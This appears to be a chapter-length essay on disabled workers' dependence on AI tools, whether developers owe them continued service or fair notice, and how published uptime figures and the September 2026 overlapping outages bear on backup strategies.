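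However, harm does not always grow in proportion to time. An hour in a chair with a broken tilt may be uncomfortable, while a week may cause a pressure injury. In other cases nearly all the harm occurs at once, as when a breakdown makes someone miss an operation. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by expecting a failure. Two wheelchair users told Emanuel that they go through life fearing a flat tyre or a faulty motor. Someone who turns down a job far from home because of this fear is harmed even if the chair never breaks.

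A device supplier's records show how often a device failed and for how long, but not whether the user was about to leave for work or had a spare wheelchair.

### Two failures of an AI tool

Suppose a deaf applicant relies on automatic captions for a 45-minute job interview by video, and the captions stop for half an hour. The applicant loses two thirds of the interview, but the service would still meet a monthly uptime target of 99.9% if it had no other outages that month.

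Each fallback has a drawback. The interviewer could type the questions, which is slow. The applicant could hold a phone with another captioning app near the loudspeaker, but only if the app was already installed and did not depend on the failed service. A human captioner would probably not be available at such short notice. Postponing the interview might be the best solution, but that depends on the interviewer's goodwill, and the applicant may have to disclose a disability they had planned not to mention.

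If the failure cuts the chance of an offer from 30% to 10%, and the job pays $10,000 a year more than the applicant earns now, the expected loss is $2,000 in the first year alone.

Now suppose a worker with dyslexia uses an AI tool to draft and check emails, and the tool fails for two days. This failure lasts 96 times as long. But most emails can wait a few hours, and the worker can use a spelling checker or another chatbot, or ask a colleague to read the important ones. If the worker spends three hours a day writing and takes twice as long without the tool, the failure adds six hours of work. At $30 an hour, that costs $180. The worker also gets somewhat more tired and perhaps makes a few embarrassing mistakes.

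These amounts are invented, and different circumstances could reverse the result. The worker might lose more than the applicant if the employer allowed only one AI tool and a funding bid was due on the second day. If the interviewer readily agreed to start again the next morning, the caption failure might cost almost nothing. The frequency of failures also matters, since a two-day failure every month would cost the worker $2,160 a year, slightly more than the applicant's expected loss from a single bad half hour.

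## Dependence on a tool and when it creates an obligation

Losing captions for half an hour may harm the deaf applicant more than losing an email tool for two days harms the worker with dyslexia, largely because the applicant has no good fallback. The applicant depends on the captions, but that alone does not settle whether the company that supplies them owes the applicant anything. People depend on many businesses, such as the only petrol station in a village, and few would say that every such business must stay open for ever.

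### What dependence is

A person functionally depends on a tool for a task if, without it, they could not do the task, or could do it only with much more time, money or pain, or much less privacy. This dependence is specific to a task. A blind engineer may depend on AI to read screenshots of code but not to write emails. Dependence also varies with circumstances. For example, the same engineer depends on the tool less in an office with a willing sighted colleague than at home alone.

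Functional dependence is easy to confuse with habit, preference and emotional attachment. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the tool disappears, and then that an equally good one replaces it. Someone who used the tool out of habit is irritated for a few days either way. Someone who merely preferred it does the task a little less comfortably. A functionally dependent person cannot do the task without a replacement, but loses little once they have one. An emotionally attached person still feels the loss after the replacement arrives, because they wanted that particular tool.

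In practice, an equally good replacement may be hard to find. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that people develop settled ways of working with a particular model, which may not carry over to another model that can do the same job.

One person can also have several of these ties to the same tool. Kim, a participant in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* who has dyslexia and chronic fatigue, uses AI every day and needs it to read. Kim also enjoys having a chatbot that answers in Spanish, and compares it to having someone to talk to. If the service closed, Kim would lose both a reading aid and some companionship. The argument below concerns only the reading aid. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o drew public attention to a separate dispute about whether companies also owe something to people who are attached to a model.

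### Independence as control over help

Many disabled people and disability scholars disagree that the best response to dependence is to reduce it. *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* (Yildiz and Gerling, 2026) describes how the Independent Living Movement, a campaign by disabled people that began in the mid-20th century, redefined independence as control over one's own life with the necessary support. Professionals tend to measure independence by whether a person can wash and dress alone, while disabled people tend to measure it by who makes the decisions. By that measure, someone who hires an assistant to help them dress in ten minutes, and so gets to work on time, may be more independent than someone who spends two hours dressing alone.

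Nondisabled people also rely on a lot of help, though they seldom notice it. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) reports the argument of disability scholars and activists that what people call independence usually hides reliance on infrastructure, design choices and other people's unseen work. For example, a sighted programmer depends on a monitor, but people don't usually call it an assistive device.

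Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018) that designers consider interdependence, to complement the older goal of independence, not replace it. According to the summary in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), their approach involves examining relations between people, devices and surroundings, recognising that several kinds of help can happen at once, crediting disabled people for the access they create, and questioning the ranking of some abilities above others. A good example is Thomas in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, who has lost his sight and part of his hearing. He has ChatGPT read documents to him and also uses it to translate for his Spanish-speaking mother.

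Yildiz and Gerling report that critics within the disability movement fear talk of interdependence may obscure the difference between the mutual reliance of nondisabled people and the dependence that others impose on disabled people. The objection seems right for AI tools. A blind worker and a sighted manager may use the same chatbot to summarise the same chart, but if it fails, only the manager can look at the chart instead.

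Yildiz and Gerling also cite Bostad and Hanisch, who argue that interdependence supports freedom when the people involved have "fairly comparable" powers. A developer can change or remove a tool that a worker needs, while the worker can do little more than cancel a subscription. The disability-studies view therefore does more to remove the shame from dependence than to establish who owes what to whom. But it does suggest a sensible aim for any obligation, which is to give users more control over the help they rely on rather than wean them off it.

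### Compelled reliance

People who depend on a tool are worse off without it, and they face a different problem when the tool is working but they cannot tell whether its output is right. Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, call this problem "verification disability," which occurs when a system gives someone information without adequate means to test it. They use "disability" in the sense of the social model, which locates disability in the barriers around a person rather than in the person's body. By their definition, a sighted person who receives the output of a fully automated system may also have a verification disability.

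When people have no adequate way to check an AI's output, they have no reasonable alternative to trusting it, which Elavsky and Bearfield call "compelled reliance". A worker with dyslexia may depend on AI to draft emails but can check a draft by having it read aloud. A blind worker who asks the same system to describe a graph may have nothing to check the description against.

Elavsky and Bearfield illustrated the danger with a version of the telephone game. They gave ChatGPT and Claude a chart about stolen wages that Elavsky had made in 2017, and asked for a description. A new chat then drew a chart from the description alone, another described that chart, and so on. The original gave one value as "more than 19". In the ChatGPT chain, this became 19.1. By the end of the Claude chain, the other four values, originally 5.3, 4.1, 3.8 and 0.34, had become 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 0.5. When asked to describe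 the chart for a blind person, both models left out important information and named a source, the "Economic Policy Foundation", that was not on the chart.

This demonstration used one chart, and its makers did not present it as a controlled experiment. The models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But greater accuracy doesn't stop users from being compelled to rely on a model. Elavsky and Bearfield observe that the problem arises with systems that are mostly correct, because constantly distrusting such a system leaves the user worse off than trusting it.

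A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let *p* be the chance that a description is right, *g* the benefit of acting on a right one and *c* the cost of acting on a wrong one. If the only choice is to trust the description or ignore it, trusting is better when:

*p × g > (1 − p) × c*

If the tool is right 95% of the time, trusting it is better than ignoring it unless an error does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct description does good. Misdescribing a slide in a routine meeting will rarely do that much harm, but misreading the dose on a medicine label easily could.

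Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States for *More Than Just Access*. Participants were content to use AI for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails but preferred a human for financial, medical or navigation information. Having to rely on AI is most dangerous when the stakes are high and no person is available to help.

When people have to rely on a tool, their continued use of it is also poor evidence that they trust it. Emory, another participant in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, distrusts AI but uses it because finding work is so hard. A company could not fairly infer from such use that people have accepted the risks described in its terms of service.

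### How people manage dependence, and what it costs them

Disabled people have long prepared for the failure of things they need. The most obvious precaution is to keep a spare. Users of electronic aids in Griffith University's *Assistive technology in the home is choice and control, it's freedom* described backup systems as essential because a power cut or internet failure could be a serious problem.

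A backup for an AI tool is usually a second service, and many people can hardly afford the first. Amy, a deaf participant in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, kept reaching the limits of free ChatGPT but was not being paid for work and found the full version too expensive. Morgan, who is blind, avoids an app that charges by the query because the bill is unpredictable. Ethan, who is deafblind, trains a model on his own equipment, so no company can withdraw it, but few people have the expertise to do the same.

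Another precaution is to keep the skill of doing the task without the tool, which is hard because the skill may fade without the user noticing. Fussenegger and Spiel (2022), in *Depending on Independence*, describe Fussenegger's daily life with a high spinal cord injury. A device that held his wheelchair in place made it easier for him to move from the chair to his bed. Over time he lost the hard-won ability to make this transfer without the device, and he found out only when it broke. By contrast, the speech recognition software he used in 2003 worked so badly that he went back to practising handwriting, which he believes he would not have done with today's better software.

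A good tool can therefore make its own failure more harmful. A worker can guard against this by regularly doing the task without the tool, though this takes time and may cause pain or fatigue. The graduate student described earlier accepts these burdens by keeping AI out of research writing. But some abilities cannot be kept up through practice. For example, practice will not let a totally blind person see a graph.

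Many people keep a human helper as a backup. Dey and colleagues point out that a person who misreads a label can look again or admit to being unsure, while an AI system may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. But human help has drawbacks. Kim appreciates it but says it makes her "feel more disabled". Ethan has to teach helpers how to behave around him, and some become nervous or upset. A helper who reads out a bank letter also learns what is in it.

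Dey and colleagues' interviewees valued AI partly because it handled small, frequent requests and let them turn to friends and relatives only for the important ones. An outage brings all the small requests back at once. Users who rely on people for important tasks must also judge in advance which tasks are important, and must notice for themselves when the AI has failed.

Electricity companies offer a different model, in which the supplier takes on some of the work. In Great Britain, energy companies keep a free Priority Services Register for customers who may need extra help, including those with electrically powered medical equipment. The companies warn these customers of planned power cuts and give them priority support during unplanned ones. Under Australia's national energy rules, a network company must give a household with registered life-support equipment at least four business days'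 written notice of a planned interruption.

Registration burdens the customer mainly with disclosure and paperwork. An Australian household has to provide medical confirmation that it needs the equipment. Registration does not guarantee a constant electricity supply, so the household still needs a battery or somewhere to go. It also doesn't cover equipment faults. An electricity register would not have helped Fussenegger when his smart thermostats failed one winter. He had to manage the temperature overnight by having windows opened and closed until help came in the morning.

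Such registers show that a supplier can have duties to people who depend on it without having to guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong, and even if it did not make or sell the ventilator.

### The argument for an obligation

The moral case for extending duties of this kind to AI developers has four premises:

1. The developer invites people to rely on its tool for some task, or knows that they do.
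2. Their reliance is reasonable.
3. Suddenly losing the tool would do them serious harm.
4. The developer could prevent much of that harm at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, the developer has an obligation to either keep the tool working or give these people a fair transition. A transition is fair if users have enough warning to find and learn another way of doing the task, and enough help to make the change. If no substitute exists, they may also be entitled to a longer transition or to compensation.

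Inviting people to rely on something creates a stronger duty than only knowing that they do. According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his afternoon walk. Even if Kant knew this, he did nothing wrong by staying at home one day. He had not encouraged anyone to rely on him, he did not profit from it, and his neighbours had other ways to tell the time. A company that advertises its app to blind people as a way to read their post has a stronger duty, because it has invited them to rely on the app.

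Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that a company can also invite reliance through design. Lange imagines a financial adviser who follows the firm's script for winning clients' confidence. The firm cannot later excuse itself by saying it made no formal promise, because it built a system to produce reliance, knew the system would work and benefited from the result. Lange draws the same conclusion about companies that design AI companions to remember their users and respond warmly. Such a company need not continue the service for ever, but it must not cultivate reliance while withholding the protections that reliance calls for.

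Relying on a tool is reasonable if it has worked well and the alternatives are worse. The user also needs to know how long the tool is likely to last, which only the developer may know. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes a duty of candour, under which a developer would disclose the facts users need to protect their interests, both when they start using the system and while they continue. A developer that plans to close a tool in six months and doesn't say so can hardly blame a new user for relying on it for work.

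The wheelchair evidence suggests that losing an assistive device can do serious harm. A worker who loses an AI tool would more often miss a deadline or lose a job than be injured, and for many users the harm would be trivial. The premise that losing the tool does serious harm therefore holds for only some users, and the developer usually cannot tell which.

Whether dependence creates an obligation to prevent harm depends partly on the cost of prevention, which varies with the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people depend on an old model, and that running it for three more months would cost $3 million, or $1,500 per person. If an abrupt switch would cause each person 20 hours of extra work at $30 an hour, the harm is $600 per person, and the extension costs more than it saves them. But if one in 20 would lose a job that pays $40,000 a year, the lost wages alone come to $4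 million a year, and the extension looks worthwhile. Announcing the planned date three months earlier would cost almost nothing in either case. The example suggests that dependence creates a duty to give notice much more often than a duty to keep the old model running.

### What kind of duty reliance creates

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a way to distinguish between the two duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out his Principle F, which explains why people must keep promises. Suppose A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something. A knows that B wants to be assured of this and acts in order to provide that assurance, and both of them know all this. A must then do what B expects unless B agrees otherwise or there is some special justification. Because the duty depends on the assurance, B can have a legitimate complaint even if B has not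 changed any plans or lost any money.

Scanlon also proposed weaker principles. One, about preventing loss, applies when someone has intentionally or carelessly led another person to expect something, and that person will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen. It requires only reasonable steps to prevent the loss. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains that Principle F requires the person who created the expectation to fulfill it, while the weaker principles allow a warning or compensation instead.

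Most AI tools seem to fall under the weaker principle. OpenAI does not try to assure a particular blind engineer that ChatGPT will keep describing diagrams the same way, and the engineer knows this. OpenAI therefore owes the engineer a fair transition, but not indefinite access to the same model. Principle F applies when a developer makes a definite commitment. If a developer announces that a version will remain available until June, customers who want that assurance are entitled to the version until then, even if the developer would rather apologise and offer a refund.

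Critics have accused Scanlon's account of promising of being circular. When A makes B a promise, B is supposed to expect A to act because A is obliged to, but A is obliged to only because B expects it. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but still thinks the theory needs changing. A worker expects an AI tool to work tomorrow mainly because it worked yesterday, whether or not they believe the developer has a duty, so circularity is less of a problem here.

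More seriously, any theory based on expectations could let a supplier escape its duties by being unreliable. Scanlon discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Likewise, under such a theory, a company that had closed a dozen products without warning might owe nothing to the users of its next one, because they should not have expected it to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Nick Leonard's objection that these theories fail people with severe cognitive limitations, who may be unable to form the right expectations. The theories would then exclude some of the people who most need a stable tool.

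The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a basis for the duty that avoids both problems. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that people have special responsibilities towards those whose interests are vulnerable to their actions and choices, and that the responsibility is stronger the more they can affect those interests. On this view, the developer's duty depends on how badly its decision could hurt users, not on what they expected. That harm depends in turn on whether users have an alternative.

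On its own, Goodin's principle may demand too much, because a successful company would acquire responsibilities to anyone who came to need its product, even if the company couldn't have predicted that need. The four-premise argument limits these responsibilities according to whether the company invited or knew of the dependence and how burdensome preventing harm would be. But vulnerability explains why a company should take more care over a blind worker's only means of reading a document than over a sighted worker's favourite shortcut, even if it has told both the same things.

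Some legal claims are based on reliance. Under the US doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise that the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on, if the person did act on it and injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, an 1898 Nebraska case, a grandfather gave his granddaughter a note for $2,000 so that she would not have to work. She left her job, and the court enforced the note against his estate although she had given nothing in return. But estoppel normally requires a promise, and a company that only keeps a chatbot running has not clearly made one. The moral claim is therefore wider than this legal one, and much of what each company owes depends on other areas of law.

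Lange accepts that reliance on AI companions can create duties, but would resist extending those duties to tools. When an office suite fails, Lange writes, its users are "disappointed but not wronged", because they had only predicted how it would perform. But an AI companion leads people to expect commitment and care, which are claims on how someone treats them.

This is plausible for someone who can open another word processor, but less so for a worker who has lost their only practical way to read documents because the supplier chose to close the product without notice. The worker's complaint is that the supplier knew what would happen, could have prevented it cheaply and didn't. This complaint doesn't depend on a personal relationship. Lange may well be right that companion apps involve an additional wrong, but the supplier still has the ordinary duty to prevent serious loss.

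### Four hard cases

The premises are easiest to accept for a company that sells a paid app to disabled people, and less obvious in the following cases.

| Case | Invited or known? | Reasonable reliance? | Serious harm? | Acceptable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free image-description app | Invited | Yes | For some users | Usually |
| Volunteer's screen-reader add-on | Invited | Partly | For some users | Notice only |
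| General chatbot never sold as an aid | Known | Usually | For some users | Usually |
| Tool whose users were warned | Either | Depends on alternatives | For some users | Usually |

Whether an app is free makes little difference to the argument, since Scothorn had paid nothing for her grandfather's promise. A free app can also be more dangerous to rely on than a paid one, because it attracts people who cannot afford a fallback. Price matters mainly because a company that earns nothing from an app may be unable to afford to keep it running. If the company is running out of money, it may owe its users little more than an early and honest warning.

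Suppose a programmer writes a free add-on that lets a screen reader send pictures to an AI model, and pays the API bill personally. After two years, 3,000 blind people are using it and the programmer has a new baby. Users couldn't reasonably demand that the programmer keep working every evening, and they should expect a one-person project to end at some point. But it takes very little to post a notice, wait a few weeks and publish the code so that someone else can take over. Disappearing overnight would still be wrong if the programmer could easily have done this.

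A developer that sells a chatbot to everyone may never have offered it as an assistive device, but it should know that some disabled people use it as one. This case matters most because so many disabled workers use general products. Researchers have published many accounts of blind people using chatbots to read documents and interpret images, and an attentive company would know of them. Likewise, an electricity company knows that some homes contain ventilators before it knows which ones, and it can use a register to find out.

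Carleton University's *Enabling Independence* (2026), a project on safety standards, recommends that designers and standards recognise the growing use of consumer technology for personal support. It also recommends that products remain usable when components fail, especially if people need them for essential daily activities. This seems fair for common uses such as reading images aloud, but holding a developer responsible for every private use would be unfair. If someone had built a memory aid around a quirk in one model's phrasing, the developer could not have foreseen the harm of removing the quirk, and would owe the user nothing special until told about the memory aid.

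Many AI products carry a warning that users should check the output because it may contain mistakes. The warning concerns accuracy, so it does not cover the risk that the product will soon shut down. It is also of little use to people who cannot check the output, such as a blind worker given a description of a graph. This inability to check is where what Elavsky and Bearfield call compelled reliance begins.

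A warning about continuity can do more, because people who are clearly told that a tool is a trial ending on 1 March can try it and decide not to build a job around it. The warning works best before they have let other arrangements lapse, and only if they have another option. A vague line in the terms of service that the company may withdraw anything at any time doesn't help people plan in this way. Lange makes a similar point about financial advisers, who cannot use a sentence in the contract to cancel the obligations created by months of personal attention. A blanket warning therefore weakens the claim of a user who had good alternatives, but has little effect on the claim of a user who had none.

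### Objections

One objection is that these duties would hurt the people they are supposed to protect. If inviting disabled users creates an obligation, companies may stop inviting them. A company could take accessibility claims off its website, avoid researching who depends on its product, and add terms forbidding its use as an aid.

There is some evidence for this effect in employment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found in 2001 that the employment of disabled men, and of disabled women under 40, fell sharply after the Americans with Disabilities Act began to require employers to accommodate them. They thought the Act was a likely cause, although other researchers have disputed this. A company can also exclude people without saying so, by restricting what its product will do. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people with cognitive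 impairment by interviewing them or their caregivers. They found that protective limits on AI systems helped people with severe impairment but could restrict the autonomy of people with mild impairment. A developer worried about its obligations might impose such limits on everyone.

The objection is strongest against a heavy duty based on what a company admits to knowing. It has much less force against a light duty that covers any reliance the company could reasonably foresee. The company would then gain nothing by staying ignorant, and if it gave all customers the same notice, disabled people would not have to identify themselves. A company also does nothing wrong by promising less, if it is honest about it. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) advises developers not to promise continuity unless they have structures to enforce the promise. A small company that openly offers a tool for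 one year gives disabled customers useful information, unlike a large company that seeks their business in its advertising but disclaims responsibility for them in its terms.

Any duty that costs money will deter some companies. A start-up that had to guarantee years of service might drop a risky product for blind people, who would then be worse off than if it had launched the product and failed. This is a good reason to keep requirements for continued service modest and to vary them with a company's resources.

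Another objection is that supporting disabled people is the state's responsibility. All citizens should share the cost through taxes, and it seems arbitrary to put it on whichever company happened to make something useful while a rival that never built anything accessible owes nothing. Work on dependency gives this objection some support. Yildiz and Gerling describe the philosopher Eva Kittay's view that a theory of justice should start from human dependency, and they cite critics who worry that appealing talk of interdependence avoids the difficult politics of paying for long-term support.

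The state probably should pay for much of the help that disabled workers need, including fallbacks. But a duty to provide support is different from a duty not to withdraw it abruptly. In common-law countries, a passer-by generally has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who begins a rescue may be liable for leaving the stranger worse off, partly because other potential helpers may have left. A cheap AI tool can displace other help in the same way. If an employer stops paying a human captioner because automatic captions are good enough, and the automatic captions are then withdrawn, the deaf employee is worse off than if the tool had never existed.

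A government also cannot take some of the necessary steps without the developer's cooperation. It can fund a human reader or require companies to give notice, but it does not know when a developer plans to retire a model and normally cannot run the model itself. The objection therefore limits how much a developer should have to spend on its dependent users, but does not excuse the developer from telling them in time.

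## Uptime and service failures

The most obvious obligation a supplier could have to people who depend on its tool is to keep it running, and suppliers already measure how well they do this. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the uptime of their services on public status pages, usually for the last 90 days. The value of even a high figure, such as 99.6%, to a disabled worker depends on how many hours were lost, when they were lost and what the company counted as working.

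### From percentages to hours

There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so each tenth of a percentage point of uptime is worth about 2.2 hours.

| Uptime | Time lost in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 21.6 hours |
| 99.4% | 13 hours |
| 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| 99.9% | 2.2 hours |
| 99.95% | 65 minutes |
| 99.99% | 13 minutes |

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot, based on the companies' status pages on 4 September 2026. The difference amounts to about five more hours of downtime for claude.ai.

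A 90-day uptime average counts a failure at 3 a.m. the same as one at 3 p.m. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, is at work for about 514 of the 2,160 hours in that period. If all of ChatGPT's downtime fell within those hours, its uptime for that person would be 98.5%.

Service failures seem to cluster in the working day. Anthropic (2026) listed 14 incidents affecting its services between 12 and 24 August. Ten began between 9am and 5pm on a weekday in New York, hours that make up less than a quarter of the week. The period is short and the cause is uncertain, though demand is presumably higher at those times.

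### What counts as working

A provider's staff label the status of each part of its service, and software calculates an uptime percentage from those labels. OpenAI's status page runs on software from incident.io, whose guide *Status Pages* says that a component counts as down during a full or partial outage, but as up during maintenance or "degraded performance". A caption service whose text arrived 20 seconds late all day could therefore have 100% uptime, even though a deaf worker could not use it to follow a conversation.

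Choosing the label takes judgement. OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026), a notice from 30 November, classed errors in conversations and voice mode as a partial outage. Five days later, OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations* (2026) initially classed errors in some conversations as degraded performance. A blind worker who sent a picture and got no answer might have had the same experience on both days, but only the first label lowers the uptime figure. The record may also leave an incident out. Notebookcheck found OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, at 100% the day after an incident that OpenAI had listed as affecting four Codex components.

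The two companies' percentages are not comparable either. Anthropic's page appears to use Statuspage, an Atlassian product. According to Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, Statuspage counts a partial outage as 30% of a major one because it affects only some users. An hour of partial outage counts as 18 minutes of downtime under this rule and 60 minutes under incident.io's, though any one user may have lost service for the whole hour or not at all.

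Averages also don't show which users lost service. OpenAI warns on its status page that availability may vary with a customer's subscription. IsDown's *ChatGPT availability degraded for free and logged out users* (2026) records a failure of about an hour in January that OpenAI said affected those two groups. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026) includes errors on 18 November for users of the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription. The service appeared normal again about five hours after OpenAI identified the problem. Disabled people who cannot afford a full subscription would have been the most affected by both failures, and they are also the least likely to be paying for a second service.

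A failure in a minor feature can seriously affect the few people who need it. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude could not join new calls in Claude Meetings, a trial feature, and added that "core functionality is not impacted". A worker who relied on the feature to keep up with meetings would have lost a core function.

### The record so far

ChatGPT's published uptime fell during 2026, while Claude's rose from a low level.

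| Company and date of the figures | Chatbot | Time the chatbot lost in 90 days | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours | 99.99% |
| OpenAI, 4 September | 99.64% | 7.8 hours | 99.94% |
| OpenAI, 26 November | 99.26% | 16 hours | 99.97% |
| Anthropic, 10 June | 98.82% | 25.5 hours | 99.17% |
| Anthropic, 26 August | 99.36% | 13.8 hours | 99.46% |
| Anthropic, 4 September | 99.4% | 13 hours | 99.5% |

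The March figures come from OpenAI (2026) and the June figures from Anthropic (2026). Availability of Claude's API had been slightly lower in the spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put it at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called this substandard for business software.

The apparent decline in ChatGPT's uptime comes partly from how uptime is counted. Under incident.io's rule, a group of components is up only when every one of them is up, and OpenAI's ChatGPT group grew from 12 components in March to 16 in November. In OpenAI's November figures, the Conversations component, which is what most people mean by ChatGPT, had 99.95% uptime, or about 65 minutes of downtime. One feature, Agent, accounted for most of the group's 16 hours of downtime. The uptime of the components a person uses is therefore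 a better measure for that person than the group's uptime. OpenAI lists no component for describing pictures or for compatibility with screen readers.

A broader definition of downtime can make the same kind of record look terrible. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* gave Claude an uptime of 85.33% over the 90 days to 23 October, equivalent to about 13 days of trouble, apparently by counting degraded service across many products. One listed incident lasted more than six days but affected a website for developers, which most chatbot users never visit.

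Incident counts have a similar weakness. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had logged about 166 incidents in nine months, or 18 a month, but an entry can be anything from a complete failure to a late billing report.

The other main source of evidence is complaints from users. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises a study by Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report service failures. Ookla analysed 471 days of US reports and counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT for two. A date counts twice if two services exceeded that threshold.

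The rise from six to 51 does not mean that AI services were down eight times as often, because more users produce more reports even if a service fails no more often. When both ChatGPT and Grok failed on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 reports in the United States and Grok at about 1,200, although Grok was down for longer. Ookla's method exaggerates the effect of user growth for a fast-growing product, because it used a single median for the whole period. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median and made it easier for a day in 2026 to exceed the threshold.

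User reports can reveal problems before a company acknowledges them. Notebookcheck observed that reports on 3 September rose before the official notices appeared. But neither user reports nor official notices would be likely to reveal a fault that affected only a few thousand blind people.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On that Thursday, three of the best-known AI services had overlapping outages, most of them during the US working morning. The times below are in UTC.

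| Service | Period | Length | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26–16:16 | 2 h 50 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30–17:07 | 3 h 37 min | Outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43–16:55 | 2 h 12 min | A "routing error" |

Accounts differ slightly on some of these times. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the end of ChatGPT's outage at 16:15. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' records that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Gemini among the failures, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping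 Service Outages* reported that Google had not acknowledged a failure.

No common cause has been confirmed, and the big cloud companies reported no outage that day. A more plausible link is the Memphis data centre owned by SpaceXAI, the company that runs Grok. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes the company's apology to unnamed partners who used its computers. ITPro notes that Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis. However, neither company has said that the Memphis outage brought Claude down, and Anthropic's records show its errors starting a few minutes before Grok's.

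In July, OpenAI (2026) attributed a ChatGPT outage to a change in its web routing that had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Affected users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes. Some people on X suggested that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but a routing error can cause such a failure without a rush of users.

### Whether a second service is a safe fallback

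Suppose a blind worker subscribes to two AI services, each with 99.5% uptime. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%. Over 90 days, the expected time with both down is about three minutes. A third independent service with the same uptime would reduce that to about one second.

Independent failures sometimes coincide, so the 93 minutes on 3 September do not disprove this arithmetic. But assuming independence understates the expected overlap. If both services fail only during the same working hours, it rises from three minutes to about 14, even if their faults are unrelated.

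A shared cause has a much larger effect. Let *u* be the share of time that each service is down, and *c* the share of that downtime which comes from a cause common to both. The share of time when both are down is then roughly:

*c × u + ((1 − c) × u)²*

If each service is down 0.5% of the time (*u*) and only 10% of that downtime has a shared cause (*c*), the worker has neither service for about 67 minutes in 90 days, almost all of it due to the shared cause. This time would increase if users of a failed service switched to the other, because the extra demand would make the second service more likely to fail.

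Even so, a worker with only one of these services would be without it for 10.8 hours, so the second subscription still prevents about nine tenths of the lost time. It is hard to choose a second service that does not share the first one's weak points because, as Notebookcheck points out, customers can hardly tell which companies depend on the same infrastructure. Developers could help by disclosing their main dependencies, at least in general terms, though they may object that this would help attackers and competitors.

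A backup service also has to be ready for use. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026) tested systems that automatically move a conversation to another company's model when the first one fails. A standard design kept the service available but preserved almost none of the earlier conversation, while a design that forwarded the history preserved it in 99.2% of 750 failures. Pandey works for Metriqual, a London company, and the test covers the handover of context rather than the quality of the second model's answers. If the history is lost, people who have told an assistant about their disability and the format they need may have to explain everything again, even though the service is still running.

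Ticong recommends that businesses test their fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a task and checking whether employees can finish the task without asking for new access or rebuilding their instructions. A disabled worker could do the same for an hour on a quiet afternoon. The worker might discover then, rather than during a meeting, that the second service's website does not work with a screen reader.

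### Failures along the chain

Redundancy helps because either service will do. Most AI tools also depend on a chain in which every link has to work, and there the uptimes multiply:

*A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ*

If a task needs an app, a model, a sign-in service, an office network and a video-call program, and each is up 99.9% of the time, the whole chain is up 99.5% of the time. The worker loses 10.8 hours in 90 days, although each supplier can accurately report only about two hours of downtime.

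This also happens inside a single product. A worker who wants ChatGPT to describe a picture has to sign in, upload the file and get a reply. In OpenAI's November figures, uptime was 99.93% for signing in, 99.998% for file uploads and 99.95% for conversations. Multiplying these gives about 99.88%, or about 2.6 hours lost in 90 days, compared with 65 minutes for conversations alone. The loss would be smaller if the components often failed together. Similarly, adding a cloud company's outages would overstate the loss if the developer's uptime already includes them.

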